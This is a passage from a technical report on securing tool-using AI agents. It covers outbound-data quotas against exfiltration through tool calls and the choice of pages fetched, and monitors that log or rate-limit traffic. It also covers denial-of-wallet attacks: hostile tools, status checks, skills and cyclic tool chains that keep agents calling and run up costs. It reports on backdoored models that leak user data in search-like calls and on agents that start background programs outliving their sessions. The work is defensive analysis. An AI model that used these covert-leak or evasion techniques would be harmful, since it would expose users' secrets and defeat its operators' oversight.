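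Chromium's *charge log(url) bits budget regardless of script success/failure* explains that an early version charged only 1 bit for a failed script, so a site that wanted the first address could fail on purpose to use less of its budget. The code now charges the full amount either way. A gateway should likewise charge for every request that leaves, including those that return an error. It can answer a repeated fetch from a stored copy without charging the quota, because nothing leaves.

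Google has since decided to retire the feature along with several related ones. Its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* cites low adoption, which suggests that few developers wanted to work within such a system but is not evidence that the accounting failed.

A quota on choices can also relax the strict separation between a web session and a notes session, which bars anything the notes session writes from going back to the web. Eisenach and colleagues propose letting the session without network access choose from a numbered menu that the other session supplies. If the web session offers eight pages and the notes session replies with a number, at most 3 bits reach the web session, however much mail the notes session has read. This holds only if the reply is just the number, because any added text would count at its full length.

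### Which secrets a quota protects

The next table applies the two worst cases to secrets of different sizes, assuming that e-mail text compresses to about 2 bits per character and that the attacker can see every choice.

| Secret | Size in bits | 20 fetches, 256 free characters each | 20 choices among 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact | 1 | Leaks in one call | Leaks in one call |
| Three-digit price | 10 | Leaks in one call | Leaks in one call |
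| 128-bit key | 128 | Leaks in one call | Leaks in 13 calls |
| Random 20-character password | 131 | Leaks in one call | Leaks in 14 calls |
| One e-mail of 4,000 characters | 8,000 | Leaks in 6 calls | At most 2.5% leaks |
| Mailbox of 10,000 such e-mails | 80 million | At most 0.04% leaks | Under 0.001% leaks |

The last row makes the quota look more protective than it is. An attacker who controls the agent can have it search the mailbox for valuable information and send a summary, rather than send the first 0.04% of the mailbox. A 3,840-byte summary could do a great deal of harm.

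A quota works best when the protected data is much larger than anything the system normally sends. AI developers use quotas this way to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that caps outgoing traffic from where the weights are stored, so that stealing them would take too long even if nobody noticed. The standard assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave, and requires other controls where they are not. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends similar limits and reports that Anthropic uses them. Quotas also suit large customer databases, source code collections and document archives, for the same reason.

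A quota on outbound data does not stop the theft of a password, a key, a price or a yes-or-no fact such as a diagnosis, because each is small enough to fit within the quota. The operator should keep keys and passwords out of the model's context, as it does when the gateway attaches the API key. The assistant needs some prices and diagnoses for its work, so protecting those depends on rules about who may receive them, with the quota as a backstop against bulk theft.

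One bit will always get out. As Metere points out, an agent can signal it by sending a message or not sending one.

### Setting limits

Operators usually set a limit by recording normal use for a few weeks and choosing a value that few legitimate sessions exceed. The gateway in the earlier detection example handled 100,000 sessions a day, so a limit that 1% of sessions exceed would interrupt about 1,000 a day, and one that 0.1% exceed would interrupt about 100. Separate limits for each tool and type of task help, since a research session might need 60 fetches and a notes session only three.

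Metere's monitor at first only logs what its rate limits would have blocked, and the operator then turns on enforcement one destination at a time. The logging stage is useful because the monitor deliberately overestimates how much data a message could hide, so harmless attachments and random identifiers also use up the allowance. In Metere's tests, though, a monitor in logging mode flagged every message with data packed into a dense block of characters, but all of the data still got out.

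Normal use shows how low a quota people will tolerate, but not whether that quota is safe. If legitimate sessions need 40 fetches, a limit of 40 permits a leak of about 400 bits just through the choice of what to fetch, enough for three keys. The operator should calculate this figure for every proposed limit. Where it exceeds the size of the secret, a tighter quota would only obstruct legitimate use, and the operator needs another control.

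The gateway can tighten limits without much disruption if it starts counting only once the session has read private data. Visiting pages before the assistant calls search_mail can't reveal anything about the mailbox. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may hold private data from the start, so its count has to begin immediately. When the allowance runs out, the gateway can refuse further outbound calls but let the session finish, so the user still gets the meeting notes.

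### Limits across sessions, users and the organisation

A limit per session does little if there are many sessions. An agent that makes 20 choices among 1,000 pages in a session can reveal up to 199 bits. A user who runs 20 such sessions a day could lose about 4,000 bits a day, and 500 such users could lose about 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes. Outsiders can sometimes start sessions too. In the Salesforce cases, the agent handled entries from a public web form, and an attacker could submit any number of them. The gateway should count such sessions against a quota for the form.

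Limits on single calls do even less against a secret sent out in pieces. Rahman and Kim warn that checking each call does not establish a bound over many calls. They tested their safeguard on one action at a time, and they list splitting a secret across several calls as an untested but likely way to break it.

A per-user limit makes a slow leak take longer. Under Google's figure of 12 bits a day, leaking a 128-bit key would take 11 days. Replacing the key helps if it happens well before then. A key replaced weekly could lose 84 bits, and a thief who can test guesses on their own computers could find the remaining 44. With a new key every three days, the thief would get about 36 bits and have 92 left to guess. A limit of 12 bits a day is very tight for an assistant that browses, since it covers only one choice among 1,000 pages, so it would only suit sessions that have read something sensitive.

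Limits per user also fail for secrets that many users share. If every employee's assistant can read the same key, 11 assistants can leak it in one day without any of them exceeding 12 bits. The organisation therefore needs its own total for each destination. If that total were a hard limit, an attacker could stop everyone else's work by getting a few agents to use it up. It is safer for the limits per user to block calls, and for the organisation's total to raise an alarm and hold calls to that destination.

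### Recommendations and tests

Zhang and Pei, whose backdoored models sent out user data in calls that looked like searches, recommend restricting web tools to approved hosts and giving each tool quotas on the volume of data it sends and the randomness of its URL parameters. They also recommend that the gateway flag long unreadable arguments and any argument derived from the agent's memory, even when the call looks like a search. They further propose separating tools that read memory from tools that write to the network, and checking where open models come from and how they behave. They present these measures as future work and did not test them.

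Quotas on outbound data would probably do little against the attack described in the paper that proposes them. The paper models a long conversation in which the victim has a profile of ten items, such as name, age and e-mail address, and each successful turn leaks up to two. It estimates that about 7.8 items would leak in five turns if the user always cooperated, and 0.8 if the attack had only a 25% chance of continuing at each turn. If each item were 20 characters long, all ten would come to 200 bytes, far below any volume limit that allows normal browsing. A limit on randomness would catch the encoded form the attack uses, but not necessarily the same items in plain words. Restricting agents to approved hosts and separating their tools would help more against this attack.

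No published test appears to have measured how an outbound quota alone affects data theft through an agent's tool calls. Metere tested a ten-stage monitor, and the results with every stage enforcing do not separate the quota's effect from that of the other stages.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) provides some support for dividing a secret's size by the bits each call can carry to estimate how many calls a leak would take. In its experiments on seven models, the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information each answer revealed. The attackers questioned the model directly, for example to extract its hidden instructions, so the result applies to tool calls only by analogy.

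The closest test of an actual budget is in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026). In its set-up, a small local model reads private documents and a cloud model helps it answer questions. The cloud should learn nothing private beyond the answer. The researchers planted a secret code in the documents. Without a budget, the combined system put the code in 46 of 48 answers. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), one way of combining the models never revealed the code, and another never revealed it at 16 nats. Zero in 48 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the method's formal guarantee does not cover the 16-nat budget.

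The budget did little harm in that test, because the median answer used 10 nats and two-thirds used no more than 16. A gateway could not simply copy the 16-nat figure. Sixteen nats is about 23 bits, which would allow fewer than four characters if the gateway measured data by length.

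## How retained tool results multiply cost

An agent can stay within every quota on outbound data and still run up a large bill, because the provider charges for every earlier tool result again at each later model call. The bill therefore grows mainly with the data the agent takes in, which those quotas don't measure.

### Why the total grows with the square of the calls

Let P be the number of tokens in the first model input, T the size of each tool result, and N the number of model calls in the session. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T and the third P + 2T, so call number i processes P + (i − 1)·T. Adding up all N calls gives:

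total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The N·P term covers the standing instructions, tool descriptions and request, which the model processes on every call. The rest comes from retained results. The model processes the first result N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and the last once.

For the office assistant, P is 2,000 and T is 1,000. Ten calls process 65,000 input tokens and 40 calls process 860,000, so four times as many calls cost about 13 times as much. Only 41,000 of those 860,000 tokens are distinct.

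The formula assumes that all results are the same size and that the model's own output is short, but one huge result can account for most of a session's token use. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a test run, with no attacker, in which an agent that kept its full history processed 45.8 million input tokens, although no single input exceeded about 912,000. The largest jump came after a search within a web page returned about 2.5 million characters. The agent then carried its accumulated history through 44 further requests.

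Zhang and colleagues measure the growth in input with a cost amplification factor, which is a session's total input tokens divided by the input tokens of its first model call. The office assistant's factor is 32.5 after 10 calls and 430 after 40. The factor works for comparing sessions on one host but can mislead across hosts, because a short first input inflates it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. A 40-call session with that start would process 1.29 million tokens, for a factor of 101. With a 100-token start, it would process fewer tokens, 784,000, but have a factor of 7,840.

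### What cached-input discounts change

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million ordinary input tokens, $2.50 for input written to the cache and $0.20 for input read from it. The table applies those prices to the office assistant. It excludes the model's output and assumes that every call reads the earlier history from the cache.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Amplification factor | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
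|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 32.5 | $0.13 | $0.04 |
| 40 | 860,000 | 430 | $1.72 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 2,575 | $10.30 | $1.26 |

Caching makes the 40-call session about 84% cheaper, and going from 10 calls to 40 multiplies the cost by about 7 instead of 13. The cost still has a quadratic term, but with a smaller coefficient. From the 26th call onwards, rereading old material has cost more in total than writing new material to the cache.

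Discounts on cached input have become deeper on newer models. Anthropic charges a fortieth of the ordinary price for it on Claude Fable 5.1, and Park and colleagues list it at a twentieth for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even so, they found that cached input was the largest cost in long sessions. As conversations grew longer, its share of the total rose from 13% to 53% in one group of sessions and from 30% to 73% in the other. Among sessions with similar context sizes, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much.

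A discount also lasts only while the cache is intact. By default, Anthropic's cache expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, and any change to the tool definitions invalidates all of it. If the cache failed just before the assistant's 40th call, that call would cost about $0.10 instead of $0.01. The gateway should therefore time out slow tools, and the host should lock the list of tools when the session starts so that an outside server cannot change it mid-session.

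Savings from caching vary considerably between providers. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 sessions on each of two services. On Mistral's, 58% of the input came from the cache and the cost fell by half, while on Groq's only 2% did and the cost fell by less than 1%. An operator should calculate costs from the cached token counts in the trace, not the advertised discount.

### Denial of wallet before agents

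*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) describes how the attack works in serverless computing, where a cloud company runs a developer's functions on demand and charges for running time. A flood of requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server makes a serverless platform start more copies of the function, so the service stays up and its owner pays for the extra running time. Earlier writers had called this "denial of capital" or a "financial exhaustion attack", and an OWASP report on serverless security was one of the first publications to call it "denial of wallet".

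Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, so they reasoned from ordinary denial of service and ran simulations. They expected slow attacks to be hard to notice, since an attacker who only wants to raise the bill does not need to overwhelm anything at once. They also noted that timeouts and throttling can turn the attack back into a denial of service, because the victim's own limit then stops the work. The same tradeoff applies to agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hostile tool result can use up a session's budget and interrupt the task or, if there is no budget, keep adding to the bill.

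An attacker has to keep sending requests to run up charges on a serverless function. Agents are more vulnerable in this respect, because the victim's own host receives a hostile tool result once and then resubmits it with every later model call.

### Three quantities an attacker can raise

Each model call costs its input tokens times the input price plus its output tokens times the output price, and a session costs the sum of its calls. Zhang and colleagues identify three quantities a hostile tool can increase to raise that sum: the input the host keeps, the output the model generates, and the number of calls. The next table increases each of these in the office assistant's 10-call session, again at Claude Sonnet 5 prices, with output at $10 per million tokens. Only the row that increases output includes output cost.

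| Session | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls, results of 1,000 tokens | 65,000 | $0.13 | $0.04 |
| Results four times as long | 200,000 | $0.40 | $0.13 |
| 2,000 tokens of output at every call | 155,000 | $0.51 | $0.30 |
| Four times as many calls | 860,000 | $1.72 | $0.27 |
| Four times as many calls, with results four times as long | 3,200,000 | $6.40 | $1.00 |

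Cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of tool results, but much faster with the number of calls. The victim pays the output price when the model writes text, then the input price each time the host sends that text back as part of the history.

Without caching, extra calls add by far the most cost. But the caching discount does not apply to new output, so with caching, a model that writes 2,000 tokens at every call costs slightly more than one that makes four times as many calls. An operator whose caching works well therefore has more reason to cap the length of the model's output.

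### The DoW-Bench measurements

Zhang and colleagues built a test system, DoW-Bench, to see how much a hostile tool could raise these costs. The tool offered an ordinary function and returned results that encouraged further work. Each session started fresh with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens. The main study covered 243 sessions on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen 3 235B.

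The highest amplification factor was 14,293, in a session with Mistral Large. The very short trigger probably kept the first input small, which inflates the factor as described above. For an assistant that starts with 2,000 tokens, the same factor would mean about 29 million input tokens. Honest sessions can also have factors well above 1. Their medians ranged from 1 to 55 across the six families, and the highest single factor was 209.

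The dollar figures are easier to interpret. They cover 78 sessions on models with a listed price, from a slightly larger set of 256.

| Quantity the attack mainly raised | Priced sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input kept | 63 | $0.86 | $3.40 | 48 |
| Output generated | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 | 1 |
| Number of calls | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 | 2 |
| None (honest sessions) | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |

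51 of the 69 attack sessions cost more than $0.10, while the most expensive honest session cost $0.025. Attacks on output and attacks on the number of calls had only three sessions each, too few to rank them against the other attacks. These costs exclude cache discounts, so the real bill could be considerably lower.

A cost of $0.10 also does not cleanly separate attacks from honest work. The comparison included only nine honest sessions, and longer honest tasks in the same researchers' later tests averaged about $0.11.

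A few dollars is a minor cost for one session, but it adds up across a company. If 500 employees each ran 20 sessions a day with the hostile tool, the mean attack cost of $0.82 per session would total $8,200 a day. At the honest mean, the same sessions would cost $140 a day.

Most of the damage came from long sessions. Across the model families and the four main attacks, the amplification factor correlated at about 0.8 with both the number of turns and the number of tool calls. Llama 3.3 usually gave up on the plainest attack, and all nine sessions of that attack ended within two turns, with a mean factor of 23. An attack that started small and grew kept the same model working longer and reached a mean factor of 386.

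A separate test by Zhang and colleagues supports this. It compared attacks with honest sessions that made the same four tool calls, and the attacks cost between 12% less and 31% more. With so few calls, a hostile tool has little opportunity to multiply the cost.

The main study used old models. OpenAI's documentation lists a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024, two years before the study, and the company has since moved on to GPT-6. Newer models might recognise pointless work sooner, but they might also persist for longer because developers now train them for long tasks. There is some reason to worry about persistence, since the plainest attack in the study produced a median factor of 5,778 on GPT-4o and only 107 on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The exact figures probably do not apply to current models, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any host that keeps its full history.

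### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

The host can stop the quadratic growth by limiting how much history it sends, though deciding what to leave out is difficult. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows that capping the size of every input makes the total rise only in proportion to the number of calls. If the office assistant's host capped each input at 10,000 tokens, 40 calls would process 364,000 tokens instead of 860,000.

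Zhang and colleagues compared three policies for retaining tool results on 12 tasks, using models from Groq and Mistral. The first kept every result in full. The second kept the newest result and replaced earlier ones with a short note of their source. The third replaced results with summaries of their facts, which the host's code wrote without calling another model. The tasks came in two versions. In one, later results repeated the facts from earlier ones, so the model no longer needed the old ones. In the other, each result held a different record that the final answer needed.

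| Policy for old results | Extra cost of keeping everything instead, Groq | Same, Mistral | Tasks solved when old results mattered, Groq | Same, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | – | – | At least 10 of 12 | At least 10 of 12 |
| Delete | 22.3% | 35.9% | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Compress | 21.2% | 30.0% | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The cost columns come from the version in which results repeated earlier facts. Compression saved nearly as much as deletion, and with it agents solved almost all the tasks that they failed with deletion. The office assistant would have the same trouble with deletion, because the host would have removed the correspondence that the notes were supposed to cover by the time the assistant had read the supplier's website.

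The savings were small, typically around a hundredth of a cent, because the sessions were cheap. The formula suggests much larger savings for long sessions. If the assistant's host kept only the newest result, a 40-call session would process 119,000 tokens, about a seventh of the full-history total.

Deleting old tool results can save tokens without harming an agent's work. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that kept only its last five tool calls and their results used 63.9% fewer tokens than one that kept everything, and did better at the task. The agent was filling in forms, and older results described outdated states of the form. Deletion is therefore reasonable where each result replaces the last, as with repeated checks on an order's status, but not where each result adds a fact.

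Anthropic reports that clearing old tool results cut token use by 84% in its own 100-turn web search test. Cost would fall by less, because most of the removed tokens would have been cheap cached ones.

Deleting old results also costs money. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that it invalidates the cache from the edited point, so the host has to pay to write the rest again. Suppose the office assistant has 20 results in its history and the host deletes the oldest 15. Writing the remaining five again costs more than reading them from the cache, but the deletion pays for itself by the fourth call at Claude Sonnet 5 prices. At Claude Fable 5.1 prices, where cached input is much cheaper relative to new input, it takes until the 17th. Removing many results at once is therefore better than removing a few at every call.

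Having a model write the summaries adds another charge. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) counts everything the summarising model reads at the full input price. The model would also read the hostile text, so an attacker might influence what it keeps. Summaries written by ordinary code avoid both problems, but each kind of result needs its own code.

Tests on current models suggest that careful trimming is worthwhile but has drawbacks. Park and colleagues combined several ways of trimming history and saving calls, which cut average cost by 23% with little loss of accuracy. But 17% to 29% of tasks became more expensive, probably because there was little to remove or the agent had to look something up again. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, an agent that managed its own history halved its input and cut the estimated cost by about two-thirds, but it wrote more than twice as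 much output and took 17% longer.

Trimming history also doesn't limit the number of calls. If the office assistant's host compressed every result to 100 tokens, a 40-call session would process 158,000 tokens instead of 860,000. But a hostile tool that kept the agent going for about 113 calls would bring the total back to 860,000.

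## How an agent is kept calling tools

A session ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, unless the host stops it first. Anything that makes the task look unfinished therefore prolongs the session, and billed input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

A crude way to keep an agent calling tools is to plant an instruction to repeat some action forever. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), earlier researchers put agents into endless loops this way with a success rate above 80%. But an agent can also keep calling tools because each call seems reasonable, sometimes without any attacker.

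### Results held back behind further steps

Suppose a hostile server provides the office assistant's fetch_page tool. The assistant requests the supplier's website, and the server responds that the request is in progress and needs another call. It repeats this response several times before returning the page. If the server also requires a long piece of text in the arguments of every call, the model has to write that text, and the victim pays for it at the price of output tokens.

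*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) measured this attack on six models and two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each of the 464 test queries needed one tool. The hostile tools kept their original names and eventually returned the original results. The largest increase was for Mistral Large on BFCL, where average output per query rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest was a factor of about 66, for ByteDance's Seed 32B on ToolBench.

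At the Claude Sonnet 5 price, 57,255 output tokens would cost about $0.57. The host also sends them back to the model as input with each later request. If the model spread them evenly over six tool calls, that would add about 200,000 input tokens, or another $0.40 without caching. Capping the length of each model output does little to prevent this. The test capped each output at 16,384 tokens, but six outputs of about 9,500 tokens would all fit under that cap.

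Most tasks still succeeded under attack. With Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench, 96.2% of the attacked queries ran long and ended in a correct answer, while 98.1% ended correctly without the attack. This gap of 1.9 percentage points was the smallest among the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and the others ranged from 5.5 to 19.1 points. Some of the gap may not come from failed tasks, because the attack figure leaves out queries that the agent answered correctly without running long.

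A correct final answer hides the attack because most checks look only at the answer. The user gets the page they asked for, and an evaluation that scores finished tasks records a success. Filters for harmful or off-topic content find little because each extra call looks like a step the tool requires. Zhou and colleagues tested two safety models that read the whole session. They also asked the agent's own model whether it should abort. Each method flagged under 3% of the attacked sessions, although the same methods often caught an older attack that distracts a model with unrelated puzzles. The attack shows up in the session's length and cost, so an operator has to record these to see it.

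These results come from a simulator in which the tools returned fixed placeholder data. A production agent with several tools might give up on a slow one and use another, so the success rates may not carry over.

### A status that never settles

A tool can also prolong a session even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that sell software subscriptions with an agent included in the price. The attacker is a customer who connects a status tool to the agent, then asks it to do an ordinary task and confirm that a background operation has finished. The tool reports the operation's real state, but the operation stays unfinished as long as other changes keep arriving, so the agent keeps checking.

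In one test, the agent had to create a channel for a team, post a message in it, and confirm that the team's directory had finished synchronising. With no other changes to the directory, the open model Qwen3.8-27B finished in 5 calls. With a steady stream of changes, it made 40 calls, 36 of them to the status tool, and stopped only because it reached the test's 40-turn limit. On a similar request with a limit of 200, its calls rose from 5 to 200 in all three runs. The agent created the channel and posted the message every time.

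The researchers then varied the conditions of the 40-turn test. The table gives the median of three runs for each.

| Condition | Total calls | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|
| The user does not ask for confirmation | 4 | Normally |
| No new changes arrive | 5 | Normally |
| The tool checks only the changes present at the first call | 22 | Normally |
| Ten changes arrive, then no more | 37 | Normally |
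| Changes keep arriving | 40 | At the limit |

The tool and the request are each harmless alone. A reviewer who tries the tool on a quiet system sees it report completion at once, and any administrator might make the request. Reviewing them separately therefore misses the problem, as it does with tools that are dangerous only in combination. Based on the third row, honest developers could partly fix this by defining "finished" by the work outstanding when the agent first asks.

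Newer models did not resist consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped by itself after 26 calls on the channel task, which had a 200-turn limit. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, its requests rose from 29 to about 2,700, a 94-fold increase. Yu and colleagues selected the cases and simulated the pending status, so these figures show what can happen but are little guide to how often it would.

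An extra status check uses fewer tokens than an extra web page because its result is short. In a comparison of 12 attacked runs, the median number of tokens rose by 8.7 times, but by only an estimated 1.6 times if reused input is counted once. Many short results can still use a lot of tokens. If every status result were 100 tokens long, 200 calls would bring the office assistant's input to 2.39 million tokens.

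### Errors that invite another try

Retrying a failed call is often correct, because many faults pass within seconds. Retrying wastes resources when the fault is permanent, because the model may keep trying to finish the task, and each failed attempt makes the next model call longer. Retries multiply when several programs make them. If the model calls a broken tool five times, and the tool's software tries the underlying service four times for each call, the service receives 20 requests.

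A hostile tool can keep an agent retrying by rejecting good input, but the best evidence on retry loops concerns accidents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending between 2023 and April 2026, found in the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, mostly frameworks for building agents. It also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit that a framework lacked. Of the 110 entries, 27 concerned retry loops, more than any other cause.

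The breakdown by cause is approximate. A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with the first on their causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much better, at 0.84, on the type of report, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request. Khan found the incidents by searching for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop" in projects that already had such problems. The catalogue therefore shows that these failures recur across independent projects, but not what share of agents suffer them.

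Two entries concern Claude Code. Both involved a loop in compaction, the step in which the host shortens a conversation that has grown too long. In one, a user spent $235 in four days, and the developers fixed the fault two days after the report. The record of the other incident refers to at least ten more reports of the same pattern, filed by users between August and December 2025. Some operators rely on compaction to control costs, but here it increased them.

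### Tools that send the model to one another

A loop can involve several tools. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang et al., 2026) defines a cycle as a chain in which a tool's description or result prompts the next call, until the chain returns to a tool already used. A hostile server could offer the office assistant one tool for checking its notes, another for improving them and a third for approving them. If the approval tool sent the notes back for another check, the agent would start again, and each step would still look like careful work.

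Lee and colleagues built 14 simple tools of this kind on three MCP servers and added them to the 44 ordinary tools of Qwen Code, a coding agent. They then gave the agent seven programming problems that every model tested could solve without the hostile tools. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Tokens, ordinary tools | Tokens, hostile tools added | Increase | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
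| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 176 to 449 seconds |
| MiniMax M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 82 to 2,260 seconds |
| Qwen3 Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 77 to 727 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 222 to 1,580 seconds |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 89 to 925 seconds |

The 142-fold increase is therefore one model's average, and it is large partly because that model's normal token use was small. GLM-4.6 had a lower ratio but used about five times as many tokens as MiniMax M2. At the Claude Sonnet 5 price for uncached input, 33.8 million tokens would cost about $68. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens, 971 times its normal amount. The test allowed sessions of up to 1,000 turns, so a tighter limit would have reduced these figures.

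In a second test, a general-purpose agent chose among 100 ordinary tools and the 14 hostile ones, and the effect on its answers depended on the task. On difficult science questions, most models used between 2.5 and 10.8 times as many tokens while their accuracy barely changed. On short programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy, either because the loops used up the budget or because the forced revisions broke working code. An operator who watches accuracy might notice the failures on programming tasks but would miss the extra token use on science questions.

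Adding ordinary tools to the hostile ones did not weaken the attack. In most comparisons, the agent used at least as many tokens as with the hostile tools alone, perhaps because normal calls made the repetition less regular. Making the model terser did not help much either. When Lee and colleagues blocked words such as "wait" that tend to start another round of reasoning, one model still used 15 times its normal number of tokens on mathematics problems, because the attack added more steps even though each one was shorter.

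### Instructions in an installed skill

Some agents let users install skills, which are packages of instructions for doing a particular job, often with a program attached. A skill has a more privileged position than a web page because the host places its instructions in the model's standing input. It can prescribe a long procedure before the agent has called any tool.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a hostile skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The skill fetched ordinary data such as news headlines, but only after a made-up verification process with several stages and possible retries. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they used commercial models and a complete installation with its usual tools and stored conversation. The table compares an ordinary request with the most demanding version of the skill.

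| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Cost | Input tokens, hostile skill | Cost | Correct result with the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | $0.02 | 218,697 | $0.29 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | $0.008 | 154,844 | $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | $0.19 | 310,394 | $1.01 | No |

Across all versions of the skill, input rose by 2.74 to 16.40 times. The dollar figures are upper bounds because they include cached input at full price, and over 90% of the input in the attacked sessions came from the cache.

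The skill demanded long text from the model, as the hostile tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* did, but these agents could run programs and wrote short scripts to produce the text. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 output tokens in total. Unlike in the simulator, the cost came from sending the installation's instructions and the growing history back to the model at every step. DeepSeek began using scripts early, and its input stayed at around 150,000 tokens however much text the skill demanded. A capable agent can thus avoid generating the long text but still be charged for the extra calls.

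Claude's failed session was also its most expensive. The conversation outgrew the model's input limit, the host compacted it, and the agent did not return the expected data. A user would have noticed that failure, but whether they would notice the successful sessions depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, a terminal may show only brief progress messages, and a scheduled task may show nothing until someone reads the logs.

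### Agents that start further agents

An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, each with its own session. If every agent starts b others, and this continues for d levels, the total number of sessions is:

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

With b = 3 and d = 3, one request leads to 40 sessions. If each resembled the office assistant's 10-call session, together they would process 2.6 million input tokens. No single session would look unusual, so the operator would have to add up token use across the whole tree to notice the problem.

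Khan attributes 11 of the 110 entries to agents that delegated work. The recurring fault is a race between agents that share a budget, which a developer who tests with one agent will never see. Suppose $1 remains and five agents each try to make a $0.60 call. If they all check the balance before any has recorded its spending, all five calls go ahead and the operator pays $3.

Agents can also keep one another busy. *Agents of Chaos* reports that agents deployed with access to e-mail, files and the chat service Discord fell into conversations that used up resources without finishing. The paper cites earlier work that found circular exchanges in seven frameworks for running several agents together. In response to harmless requests, the deployed agents readily started background programs that had no condition for stopping. Such a program can outlive the session that created it, and a limit on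 that session's model calls would not end it.

### Accident or attack

An accidental loop can leave the same record as an attack. The difference is whether someone arranged for the next call to happen, and a session's trace may not show that. In the OverServe test where ten changes arrived and then stopped, the agent made 37 calls and finished normally. A busy company directory could produce the same record without a malicious tool or user.

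Some evidence outside the session can help distinguish an attack from an accident. An accident usually follows a software change, such as an update that breaks a tool, and tends to affect everyone who uses the broken part. An attack is more likely to follow the addition of a new tool, skill or customer. Whether the task was completed is weaker evidence. Attackers who want to stay hidden have a reason to let the task finish, but many wasteful bugs also let it finish, and some of Lee and colleagues' attacks ruined the task.

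An operator can stop a session before knowing whether a bug or an attack is causing the calls. A limit on calls, tokens or spending works on an unintentional retry loop as well as on a hostile tool. The operator needs to know the cause afterwards, because a bug needs a repair, while an attack means removing the tool or closing the account and checking other sessions that used it.

Developers often fix these bugs quickly, sometimes on the day they are reported, but Khan found no case in which they prevented an overrun before any user had paid. This is limited evidence that prevention is rare, because a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include prevented ones. Some loops may be detectable before release, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou et al., 2026) addresses how to find them.

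### Who is harmed

The contract determines who pays for a hostile tool's extra calls. An operator who buys model use by the token pays for them directly. The highest loss in Khan's catalogue was about $2,150, which one user spent unintentionally. Under a flat subscription, the software company pays, and the customer has no usage bill to discourage heavy use. The 200 status checks with short results would cost about $0.53 at Claude Sonnet 5 prices with caching, excluding output. A customer who repeated them ten times a day would cost the company about $160 a month, which could easily exceed the subscription fee.

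The user can be harmed even when someone else pays. Several runs in Lee and colleagues' study used up their computing budget and produced no output. MiniMax M2's average time rose from under a minute and a half to nearly 38 minutes. Many services also give each user a usage allowance, so a prolonged session can leave too little for the next task.

These attacks also affect other people who share the same servers. While a model works on a conversation, the server keeps intermediate results for its tokens in graphics-processor (GPU) memory, in the key-value cache. Long sessions take up more of this memory for longer, which leaves less for everyone else. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs while a harmless job ran alongside the attacked sessions.

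| Measure | Model and benchmark | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy | Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 5.63 Wh | 3,159 Wh |
| Total energy | Mistral Large, BFCL | 4.24 Wh | 2,270 Wh |
| Peak share of the key-value cache in use | Mistral Large, ToolBench | 0.4% | 73.9% |
| Peak share of the key-value cache in use | Llama 3.3 70B, BFCL | 0.3% | 66.1% |
| Speed of the harmless job, tokens per second | Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 3,594 | 1,672 |
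| Speed of the harmless job, tokens per second | Seed 32B, ToolBench | 4,001 | 1,417 |

Across the tests, energy use rose by roughly 100 to 560 times, and peak cache use rose from typically under 1% to 35–74%. The harmless job ran at about half its normal speed on average. The energy figures are totals for a test run, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts.

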